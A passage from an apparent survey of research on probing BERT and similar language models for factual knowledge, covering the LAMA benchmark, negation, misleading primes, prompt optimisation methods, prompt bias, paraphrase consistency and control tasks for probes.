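Poerner and colleagues established that BERT is much less accurate when the name doesn't help, but BERT may not have guessed every answer they deleted. It may have stored the fact that Jean Marais spoke French even though his name also suggests it, so 20.2 per cent is not an estimate of how much of LAMA the smaller BERT knows. Reasoning from names is also useful in itself, as the researchers acknowledged, though it gives wrong answers for people like Ceccaldi.

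The researchers also built E-BERT, a version of BERT that doesn't depend on the name. It replaces the name's tokens with a single vector for the person, learned from Wikipedia's text and links and converted into a form that BERT can take as input. E-BERT predicted "French" for all four actors. It scored 81.9 per cent on the filtered queries about native language, but only 8.8 per cent on the unfiltered "named after" queries, because its input no longer included the spelling. BERT's layers were unchanged, so they could turn information about a person into the correct answer when the input supplied it, but they often lacked that information.

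### Adding the word "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, extended Ettinger's finding on negation to LAMA. They inserted "not" or a similar word into the queries and compared the answers to the original and negated versions. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly".

They used two measures. One is how often the first answer stays the same. The other, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the complete rankings:

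ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of candidate words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If one query ranks three words as "fly, sing, talk" and another as "sing, fly, talk", the differences are 1, 1 and 0, and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

For the larger BERT, the first answer stayed the same in 45 per cent of many-to-one queries, 54 per cent of many-to-many queries and 42 per cent of the SQuAD queries. The rank correlations were between 0.85 and 0.89. BERT did better than the other models; a version of ELMo trained partly on Wikipedia, for example, kept its first answer in 89 per cent of the many-to-one queries.

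BERT's confidence was not a reliable sign that its answer was correct. It gave "Plato" a probability of about 22 per cent in "Platonism is named after [MASK]" and about 79 per cent in "Platonism is not named after [MASK]". Kassner and Schütze note that LAMA gives a model no way to decline to answer, and they found no probability threshold that separated valid answers from invalid ones.

Overlap is an imperfect measure of whether a model understands "not". Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out that "A robin is a [MASK]" has only a few good completions, while a great many words fit "A robin is not a [MASK]", so each of them is unlikely. "Bird" can then come first just because it is closely associated with robins. The stored fact may also override "not". If so, the test reveals a failure to process negation, and the answer "fly" after "Birds cannot"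 even suggests that BERT has stored the link between birds and flying.

Ettinger avoided the problem of too many answers by comparing the probabilities of two given words. After "A robin is not a", both versions of BERT gave the false completion "bird" a higher probability than the true completion "tree", and they made the same error in every sentence of this kind. But they did well on a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", where the choice was between "easy" and "difficult". The larger BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all the negated sentences in this set, and the smaller BERT did so in 87.5 per cent. Ettinger thought BERT had probably seen more sentences like these in training.

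In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) used invented situations to keep stored facts out of the test. In one, an architect called Jessica doesn't like to sail, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she does like to do, so "sail" would be a contradiction. They reached a much more optimistic conclusion about negation than earlier researchers had. But when Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the larger BERT gave the contradictory verb in 3 per cent of cases with one wording and in 96 per cent when the second sentence contained "really does".

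Kletz and colleagues designed a stricter test of negation. They began with pairs of sentences like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]", and kept only those where the model filled the blank with the verb from the first sentence, here "smoke". Then they negated one of the sentences, which makes repeating the verb a contradiction. As a control, they negated both, which makes the repetition appropriate again. The smaller BERT was mostly insensitive to negation. The larger one reacted to a single "not" but failed the controls. Only the larger version of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, roughly followed the expected pattern, and it still often repeated the verb when doing so was a contradiction.

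So Kassner and Schütze were right about BERT, although their measure alone couldn't have proved it. The failure is also an example of a model not properly using information that can be decoded from it, since earlier studies cited by Kletz and colleagues detected negation in models' hidden states.

### Can BERT learn negation?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences. They tested this by training a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and the subjects formed ten groups whose members had the same properties. Sentences with and without "not" were equally common.

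For 70 per cent of the subjects, the model was trained on all the true sentences of both kinds. For the rest, it was trained on only one kind and had to infer the other. For instance, from a sentence describing a subject as good, it should be able to infer that the subject is not bad.

The model completed 90 per cent of the training sentences correctly but only 20 per cent of the new ones. The paper's appendix instead gives an accuracy of around 50 per cent on new sentences, no better than guessing. On either figure, the model memorised the training sentences without learning the rule. Negation was not rare in this language, which counts against rarity being the whole explanation.

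The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, and it classified every new sentence correctly. They concluded that BERT learns negation easily from labelled examples but not from filling in missing words. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than finding the right word, and the labels supplied information the first model lacked. But the result shows that BERT's design allows it to tell true sentences from false ones in such a language.

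A follow-up by Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, used a larger artificial language. BERT again got only about 20 per cent of the inferences from opposites right when the language had 1,000 adjectives, but it got 91 per cent right with 125, because each pair of opposites then occurred much more often. However, for words without an opposite, BERT tended to accept both a statement and its negation. The researchers concluded that it had learned which words appear with "not" and which appear without it, but not a general concept of negation.

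Other researchers tried to fix BERT's trouble with negation through training. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that BERT gives to a word that would make a negated sentence false. The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. More recent models handle negation considerably better. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) cites a study in which ChatGPT did much better than its predecessors.

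### Misleading words

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer before the query, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". A person would ignore the first word, but BERT answered "talk". The researchers called these words misprimes, after priming, the psychological term for the effect of an earlier word on a later response.

They used only queries that the larger BERT had answered correctly, so its score without a misprime was 100 per cent. In the first condition, the misprime was a random word, such as "Dinosaurs?" before "Munich is located in [MASK]". In the second it was the correct answer to another query about the same relation, such as "Somalia?". In the third it was a near miss, an answer that BERT itself had ranked highly but clearly below the correct one, such as "Prussia?". The fourth used the same near misses but added 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", before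 the query. The scores fell by these numbers of percentage points:

| Queries | Random word | Answer to another query | Near miss | Near miss at a distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Birthplace | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD | 33.3 | – | 68.6 | 60.8 |

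Accuracy fell most on questions about birthplaces. Of 386 correct answers, only about two stayed correct when a similar but wrong place was added to the prompt. For one person born in Moscow, adding "Kiev?" raised the probability BERT gave to Kiev to almost 100 per cent. Kassner and Schütze took such results as a sign that BERT may not have learned knowledge at all, and mainly matches the current text to similar sentences it has seen.

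That conclusion is too strong. The score started at 100 per cent, so any disturbance could only lower it. Even a random word lowered it by 12 to 52 points, so some of the drop comes from the odd form of the query. A word that has just appeared is also often relevant in ordinary text. When a hint changed the answer, it outweighed whatever BERT had stored, which may have been a weak memory rather than none.

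BERT's accuracy also depends heavily on the form of the input. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) put misleading passages next to LAMA queries. Each passage was about a different subject and usually contained a plausible wrong answer. The larger BERT's average score fell by 12.4 points, from 30.5 per cent, when they simply joined the passage to the query, but by only 0.5 points when they marked the two as separate segments.

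They suggested that this robustness comes from BERT's training to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. BERT classified only 10 to 14 per cent of the misleading passages as belonging with the query. RoBERTa, which lacks this training, was easier to mislead. Although BERT's average loss was small, the misleading passages made 3.7 per cent of its answers on T-REx worse and 3.3 per cent better.

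BERT's sensitivity to context also has benefits. The average score rose to 42.8 per cent with a relevant Wikipedia passage found by a search program, and to 63.6 per cent with the passages supplied with LAMA. A system that ignored everything before the query would resist misprimes, but it could not have used these passages.

### The answers that survive

The answers in LAMA are very unevenly distributed. In Zhong and colleagues' data, French accounts for 60 per cent of the native languages and Antarctica for 72 per cent of the continents. Zhong and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common answer would score 23.8 per cent on T-REx after the name filters, higher than the smaller BERT's 21.8 per cent.

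These results do not show that BERT has stored no facts. BERT was not given the test's most common answers, and it gets different queries right than a fixed answer would. It answers about three-quarters of the "capital of" queries correctly, whereas a fixed answer almost always fails on them. The name filters did not change that score, and near misses hurt one-to-one relations, such as capitals, less than any others. Capitals are the best candidate for facts stored in BERT, if it has stored any.

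How BERT stores these facts is less clear. Kassner and colleagues checked whether BERT and RoBERTa gave consistent answers when asked for the capital of a country and for the country of a capital. The more consistent model was consistent in 59 cases and inconsistent in one. But they also found 54,800 web pages containing the words "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia", so the models may have memorised the answer to each question separately. Static word vectors also capture many capitals.

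The models were much less consistent on relations that people write about less often. When asked which of two countries was larger and which was smaller, the better model gave contradictory answers in 99 cases and consistent answers in 54. The models also tended to complete "is the same as" with the opposite of a word, as in "high is the same as low". Words like "high" and "low" often occur together, and the models apparently learned this association without learning what "is the same as" means.

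Other answers that pass the filters may still be guesses. The smaller BERT scored 67.1 per cent on the relation "member of" both before and after filtering. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on other facts, and it scored 59.6 per cent on the same relation using only the words in the subject's name. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Neither filter catches this clue, because "FIFA" is not part of "Ghana Football Association" and the association is not a person.

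How often a fact appears in the training text may explain much of the difference between relations. Kassner and colleagues trained a very small BERT on artificial facts that it saw between one and 100 times. It recalled about 80 per cent of the facts it had seen 100 times and almost none of those seen fewer than 15 times. These thresholds can't be applied to a full-sized BERT trained on real text. But far more pages give the capital of Indonesia than the birthplace of a minor composer, so a model would have to guess the birthplace from the composer's name.

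## Recall, guessing and the wording of the question, 2020 to 2022

Petroni and colleagues had called their scores a lower bound because better wording might reveal more facts. Three teams searched for such wording, and the smaller BERT's P@1 on the T-REx part of LAMA rose from 31.1 per cent to 34.1, then 42.2, then 48.6. The teams changed only the prompt, meaning everything around the gap except the subject's name, and not BERT itself.

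### Three ways to find a better prompt

A model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded very differently from the query. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore collected many wordings for each relation. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that linked them, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gave "x was born in y". They also translated prompts into German and back to paraphrase them. Then they tested each candidate on a separate set of Wikidata facts and kept the most accurate. The resulting collection is called LPAQA.

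With one prompt per relation, the smaller BERT reached 34.1 per cent, and the larger one rose from 32.3 to 39.4 per cent. The prompt "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion", and changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about sports positions added 23 points. A weighted combination of many prompts brought the smaller BERT to 39.6 per cent. At least one prompt worked for 52.6 per cent of the facts, but only someone who already knew the answer could have picked the right prompt each time.

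Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt be a sentence. Their program starts with the subject, a few placeholder tokens and the gap. It runs BERT on a batch of known facts and computes the gradient, which describes how the log probability of the correct answers would change if a placeholder's vector moved slightly. For every word w in the vocabulary, it then estimates the benefit of putting w in that position:

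benefit(w) ≈ e(w) · ∇ log p(correct answer)

Here e(w) is the word's input vector. The program tries the most promising words, keeps the best one and repeats this for other positions. For musical instruments, it produced the prompt "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto [MASK]", where Hall Overton is the musician.

Shin and colleagues reported 42.9 per cent with five such words and 43.3 with seven, and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. Zhong and colleagues got a lower figure, 42.2, from the five-word prompts, probably because they used a slightly different vocabulary.

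BERT's layers take in vectors, and those vectors need not belong to any word. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, puts freely adjustable vectors into the prompt and trains them, while BERT stays frozen. For each relation r, it minimises

Lᵣ = −(1/|Dᵣ|) Σ log P([MASK] = o | tᵣ(s))

The sum runs over the training facts Dᵣ, each a subject s with its object o, and tᵣ(s) is the prompt with s filled in. If BERT assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the correct answers for two training facts, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Google used the same penalty to train BERT, but here training changes only the prompt. The best version started from the vectors of LAMA's hand-written words and reached 48.6 per cent.

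For each relation, OptiPrompt fits five vectors of 768 numbers each, 3,840 adjustable numbers in total, to 800 facts. Like a probe, such a prompt may succeed partly because of what it learned from its training examples.

### "Facts" from a random network

Training a prompt adds another possible source of correct answers, the training facts. Zhong and colleagues found that these facts can help a model guess the answers to LAMA's questions even though they don't overlap with LAMA's facts. For example, learning where Dante was born can help it guess where John Donne was born.

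They first tried to predict LAMA's answers without BERT. Always giving the commonest answer among the training facts scored 17.3 per cent. The name-based classifier that had linked "football" with FIFA scored 24.6. It is a Naive Bayes classifier, which picks the object with the highest value of

P(o | r) × Πᵢ P(wᵢ | o)

The first factor is how common object o is as an answer for the relation. The others are how often each word wᵢ of the subject's name occurs in the names of subjects whose answer is o. The classifier got 62 per cent of the manufacturers right but only 0.3 per cent of the capitals.

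To test whether a prompt can learn such regularities, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for networks that had no facts to recall. In one control, they gave BERT's architecture entirely random parameters. AutoPrompt got no answers right with this network, but OptiPrompt got 19.9 per cent right, compared with 50.8 per cent for the real BERT on the same queries. Nearly all of the correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. For native language, the score was 60.1 per cent because the trained vectors made the network answer "French".

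A second control kept BERT's trained layers and randomised only the token vectors. OptiPrompt still scored 45.8 per cent on "member of", while always giving the most common answer from training would have scored 2.2 per cent. OptiPrompt must therefore have picked up clues in the names as well. The idea resembles the control tasks other researchers had introduced for probes.

Trained prompts also push the real BERT towards common answers. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and correct answers from their prompts, but six of the AutoPrompt prompts still produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One of them, which contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the data on positions held. LPAQA's readable prompts can have a similar effect. Adding "a" to "has the position of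 [MASK]" raised the share of bishops among BERT's answers from 9.5 to 50.9 per cent, when the true share was 27.3 per cent.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA in two. A fact counts as easy if any of three models could predict it from the training facts: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random token vectors, or a BERT with all its parameters random. They trained every parameter of the last two on those facts. The remaining facts are hard. These are the smaller BERT's scores in per cent:

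| Prompts | All 34,039 facts | Capitals | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on hard ones. On capitals, where guessing is almost useless, every kind of searched prompt did worse than the hand-written ones. In the extreme case of musical instruments, AutoPrompt raised the overall score from 7.6 to 23.1 per cent but lowered the score on hard facts from 7.5 to 0.8. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the new prompt drew out more knowledge.

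So 48.6 per cent is not a lower bound on the facts stored in BERT. A correct answer may come from BERT, from the prompt's training, or from both, for example when the prompt leads BERT to guess from the sound of a name. The score from hand-written prompts doesn't have this problem, although it includes lucky guesses.

The rise in accuracy on hard facts, from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent, is better evidence for recall. Only OptiPrompt led BERT to answer correctly that the politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo and that William Lyon Mackenzie King, also a politician, worked in Ottawa. Zhong and colleagues concluded that OptiPrompt is better than the other prompts both at learning from training facts and at getting facts out of BERT.

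That is plausible, but a fact counts as "hard" only because three particular models failed on it, and a prompt that works with the trained BERT may find subtler patterns. Part of the gain also comes from repairing broken templates. On hard facts, accuracy rose from 0 to 39.0 per cent for citizenship and from 1.4 to 53.0 per cent for religion, and these two relations account for about a quarter of the average improvement. Petroni and colleagues were therefore partly right, because some of their wordings did hide information that BERT had.

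The controls also help in comparing models. With OptiPrompt, the larger BERT scored about two points more than the smaller one, but its random version scored slightly less than the smaller model's random version. The larger model therefore probably stores a few more of these facts.

### A balanced test, and a prompt without a subject

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a dataset similar in size to the T-REx part of LAMA and with the same 41 relations, but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. With the hand-written prompts, the larger BERT's P@1 fell from 30.36 per cent on LAMA to 16.47 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

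BERT's answers hardly changed with the new questions. The five most common correct answers cover 48 per cent of LAMA's queries on average but only 8 per cent of WIKI-UNI's. The five answers BERT gave most often covered 58 per cent of LAMA's queries and still covered 52 per cent of WIKI-UNI's.

To see where these favourites came from, Cao and colleagues removed the subject and had BERT complete prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, BERT's probabilities for the second gap correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers to the full WIKI-UNI queries. They described BERT's method as guided guessing, in which BERT takes a range of answers from the prompt and the subject moderately influences the choice.

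On this account, a prompt scores well when the answers it most often produces happen to match those in the test. The strangest example concerns people's workplaces. The hand-written prompt "x used to work in y" got 11.01 per cent right, while "x was born in y" got 40.25 per cent. The second prompt's most frequent answers were much closer to LAMA's distribution of workplaces. The gap was narrower in the smaller BERT, which scored 29.8 per cent with "used to work in". People do often work where they were born, but a model that names workplaces more accurately when asked about birthplaces is not retrieving a stored entry about workplaces.

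Cao and colleagues concluded that models like BERT cannot be reliable knowledge bases when queried in this way. Their results support that, but they don't show that BERT merely guesses. Always giving the same answer would score under 2 per cent on WIKI-UNI, so the subject must considerably affect BERT's answers. Balancing the answers also gives more weight to rare ones, which BERT had fewer chances to learn, so some of the fall from 30 to 16 per cent may reflect harder facts rather than the loss of lucky guesses.

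Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, later ran all four kinds of prompt on both datasets. They also tried to remove the prompt's influence. They took the final hidden state at the gap for the full query and subtracted the one for the same prompt without a subject:

h′ = h(prompt with subject) − h(prompt without subject)

BERT then computed its answer from h′. Asked for the religion of Albanians, it had answered "Christian", which the prompt without a subject already made about 90 per cent likely. After the subtraction it answered "Muslim". The table gives the smaller BERT's P@1, choosing only among answers of the right type, such as religions:

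| Prompts | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks from more than 12 points on LAMA to 3 on the balanced WIKI-UNI data, where LPAQA and AutoPrompt have almost no lead. The corrected LAMA scores are harder to interpret, because the subtraction penalises common answers, some of which BERT may have had good reason to give. On WIKI-UNI the correction raises every score, so the prompt's bias was hiding some information as well as inflating the LAMA results.

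Llama 2 7B, a GPT-style model from 2023, has the same problem as BERT. It scored 51.9 per cent on LAMA with the hand-written prompts but 27.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI. The correction raised the WIKI-UNI score to 31.9 per cent.

### Changing the wording on purpose

Someone who knows where a person was born gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT does the same, using ParaRel, a set of 328 hand-checked prompts for 38 relations. For each subject, they compared BERT's answers for every pair of prompts that express the same relation. They left out many-to-many relations.

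The smaller BERT gave the same answer in 58.5 per cent of the pairs of paraphrases and the larger one in 61.1 per cent, even though both chose only from answers that were correct for some subject of the relation. The larger BERT correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but it also called him "native to" Madagascar and a "Luxembourg-born person". It may have chosen Madagascar because writers mostly use "native to" for plants and animals. Consistency also varied by relation, with the larger BERT reaching 92 per cent on "capital of" and 44 per cent on "owned by".

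A system that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, so consistency is evidence of knowledge only when combined with accuracy. The smaller BERT got 45.8 per cent of the facts right with LAMA's original wording, 63.0 per cent with at least one wording, and 27.0 per cent with every wording. The 63.0 per cent figure, which a lower-bound argument would favour, includes some lucky guesses, because BERT had between eight and nine attempts per fact on average. By the stricter standard of being right with every wording, BERT knows little more than a quarter of the facts.

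Further training can remove some of the inconsistency. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give similar probabilities for different wordings of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent, and the share of facts that BERT got right with every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 per cent. When they trained for consistency without the usual fill-in-the-blank training, consistency reached 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell sharply to 16.9 per cent.

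### Matching static vectors

Cao and colleagues' test left out the subject. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, left out the rest of the sentence. They trained static word vectors on Wikipedia with fastText, a standard program for the purpose. For each query, they took the subject's vector q and picked the candidate answer whose vector c pointed most nearly in the same direction, as measured by the cosine:

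cos(q, c) = q · c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

For Paris and a list of countries, the intended answer is France. The relation affects the answer only by determining the list of candidates, so if the list of cities is the same, the method must name the same city as a person's birthplace, workplace and place of death.

This crude method scored 41.2 per cent on LAMA, against 39.6 for the smaller BERT choosing from the same candidates. On the version of LAMA without helpful names, it scored 33.4 per cent and BERT 30.7. Dufter and colleagues suggested that BERT may also answer such queries mainly by searching for associated names of the right type.

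BERT's smaller vocabulary put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. The winning fastText model had a vocabulary of a million tokens, so a great many names had their own vectors, while BERT has to build most names from 30,000 pieces. With BERT's vocabulary, fastText scored only 26.9 per cent. Its accuracy also fell as names got longer, because it averages the vectors of the pieces, whereas BERT's accuracy stayed about the same.

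Second, the candidate lists helped both systems by limiting the answers to the right type. BERT can usually identify that type, such as a country or a language, from the prompt, and it still scores 31.1 per cent when it ranks thousands of unrelated words. Static vectors are poor at identifying the type, and without a list they would often return a related word of the wrong type.

The experiment shows that associations between names are enough to score about 40 per cent on this test, so the score can't be evidence of anything more. It doesn't show that BERT answers by matching names.

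### Why BERT's scores differ between papers

BERT's 39.6 per cent in this comparison has nothing to do with the 39.6 per cent that Jiang and colleagues got by combining prompts. Such coincidences are easy to misread, because papers use the name LAMA for rather different measurements. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, classify tests of this kind by whether they adapt the query, the model or the output, and the output alone makes a large difference. All the scores below are for the smaller BERT with LAMA's hand-written prompts:

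| P@1 | Reported by | Difference from the original procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 31.1 | Petroni and colleagues | None |
| 22.8 | Jiang and colleagues | Each distinct answer counts equally, so "French" weighs no more than a rare language |
| 30.6 | Zhong and colleagues | Only answers that are single tokens for every model compared |
| 37.1 | Xu and colleagues | BERT chooses among answers of the right type |
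| 39.6 | Dufter and colleagues | BERT chooses among the relation's correct answers |
| 45.8 | Elazar and colleagues | The same restriction, with fewer relations and fewer facts |

The method of averaging affects simple baselines even more. Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0 per cent with the usual average over relations, but only 2.2 per cent when each distinct answer counts equally. Scores within one paper can usually be compared, but the difference between scores from different papers may be meaningless.

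### What in the training text causes the answers

If BERT relies on associations, its answers should depend on which words occurred together in its training text. The direct test would be to change the text and train BERT again, which is very expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effect from existing models instead. They considered three shortcuts:

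- BERT gives the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the prompt asks.
- It gives the object that most often appears with the prompt's wording, whatever the subject is.
- It repeats a sentence that it saw in training.

For the first shortcut, they compared the object that occurs most often with a subject against the runner-up. Safari, for example, shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. A plain comparison could mislead, because the top object also tends to have a higher count, so they grouped the pairs into bands by count, compared within each band and averaged:

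P(predicted | do(top)) = Σ P(predicted | top, band) × P(band)

The "do" marks an imagined intervention that makes the object the one that appears most often with the subject, without changing anything else. The effect is this probability minus the corresponding probability for objects that are not at the top. Suppose there are two bands of equal size. In the first, BERT predicts the top object 20 per cent of the time and a lower-ranked object 10 per cent of the time. In the second, it predicts them 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The effect is the average of the two differences, (10 + 30)/2 = 20 percentage points.

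The word that appears most often with the subject is often also the correct answer. To separate the two, the researchers added prompts that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]" alongside "[X] is a product of [Y]". With these prompts included, a system that always answered correctly would show an effect of only 0.2 points.

For the smaller BERT, the effects were 18.5 points for words that occur with the subject, 12.4 for words that occur with the prompt, and 3.0 for repeated sentences. Copies of BERT with random parameters showed no subject effect. The result was also stable across 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, with an average subject effect of 17.8 points. But a version of RoBERTa trained on the same text as BERT showed the reverse pattern, with 5.8 points for the subject and 16.6 for the prompt, so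 even closely related models can evidently arrive at their answers in different ways.

These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, and nobody can check that from the data. Several of the added prompts also contain "not" or "never", so part of the effect may come from BERT's poor handling of negation rather than a general insensitivity to the relation.

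The averages also hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 models, the effect of the word that most often appears with the subject was 57.6 points for "capital of" but only 1.9 points for place of birth. Elazar and colleagues note that an effect can be small because a model never retained the facts. Capitals had been the best candidates for facts stored in BERT, but the large effect makes them look weaker. The models seem to link Paris strongly with France, but they tend to answer "France" even when the prompt is "Paris is not the capital of [MASK]".

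## Why a successful probe need not reveal a representation, 2019 to 2022

Zhong and colleagues tried their trained prompts on a random network because of a worry that had come up two years earlier with probes. If a probe labels 97 per cent of words with the right part of speech, the score may reflect what the language model learned, what the probe learned, or the fact that most words have one usual part of speech. Researchers proposed several ways to separate these explanations but disagreed about most of them.

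### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They used about 40,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They gave each distinct word a new tag at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, in both the training and test sentences. For example, "dog" might become an adverb and "ran" a number.

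In a control task, Hewitt and Liang give each word a made-up tag, which no language model can have learned. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying the word from its hidden state and applying the tag that word had in training. For words that did not occur in training, it can do no better than chance.

They compared two kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo. One was the usual linear probe. The other, a multilayer probe, first turns the hidden state h into 1,000 intermediate numbers:

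softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and g replaces negative numbers with zero. ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 numbers, so the multilayer probe has over a million adjustable numbers and the linear one about 46,000. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Multilayer probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The multilayer probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is far better at memorising. Its low selectivity shows that it could have come close to the same score by memorising the real tags, so the score is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe did memorise them. The linear probe also memorised a good deal on the control task, so its selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that 26 points of its accuracy come from ELMo.

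Smaller probes did better on this measure. When Hewitt and Liang cut the 1,000 intermediate numbers to 10, accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2 per cent and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the numbers during training, did not help, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time.

The larger probe also tended to label a name as plural when the linguists had marked it as singular, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had combined two clues that ELMo itself may not combine: that the word is part of a name and that it ends in "s". Where Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

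### Comparison with an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang also used the baseline from the structural probe study, a network with random parameters on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. This network has learned nothing about how words combine, but it still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, which a probe can learn to use.

| Hidden states | Linear probe, real tags | Selectivity | Multilayer probe, real tags | Selectivity |
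|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Training ELMo's layers improved probe accuracy by less than a point, and with the multilayer probe the second layer scored slightly below the untrained network. Accuracy alone could suggest that this layer encodes nothing about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors supply.

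Hewitt and Liang drew a different conclusion from the selectivity scores. Probes learned the random tags least well from the second layer, so word identity must be harder to recover there. A probe that still gets 96.6 per cent of the real tags right from that layer probably relies on something other than word identity. The same reasoning might explain why several earlier studies found parts of speech easiest to decode from the first layer. Their argument is plausible, but selectivity can't show which information a probe used to predict the real tags.

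### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to penalising probes for memorising, because people memorise words when they learn a language. They also considered the random tags used in control tasks an odd standard, because they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task each word has only one tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table.

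They also questioned what probes are supposed to measure. In their view, it is mutual information. Let T be a word's tag and R its hidden state. The uncertainty about T, in bits, is its entropy:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The information that R provides about T is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For English, H(T) was about 3.61 bits per word. A probe on multilingual BERT reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits, so the hidden states supplied at least 3.38 bits. A better probe might reduce it further, so researchers who want the closest estimate should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the hidden states encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because the two are equivalent in terms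 of information.

But their argument has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S, so they can't contain information about T that S lacks:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Under the mild assumption that BERT never gives two different sentences the same hidden states, a sentence can in principle be recovered from its hidden states. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the plain text does. An encrypted copy of the sentence would contain just as much. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its own grammar, so its result would reveal nothing about BERT.

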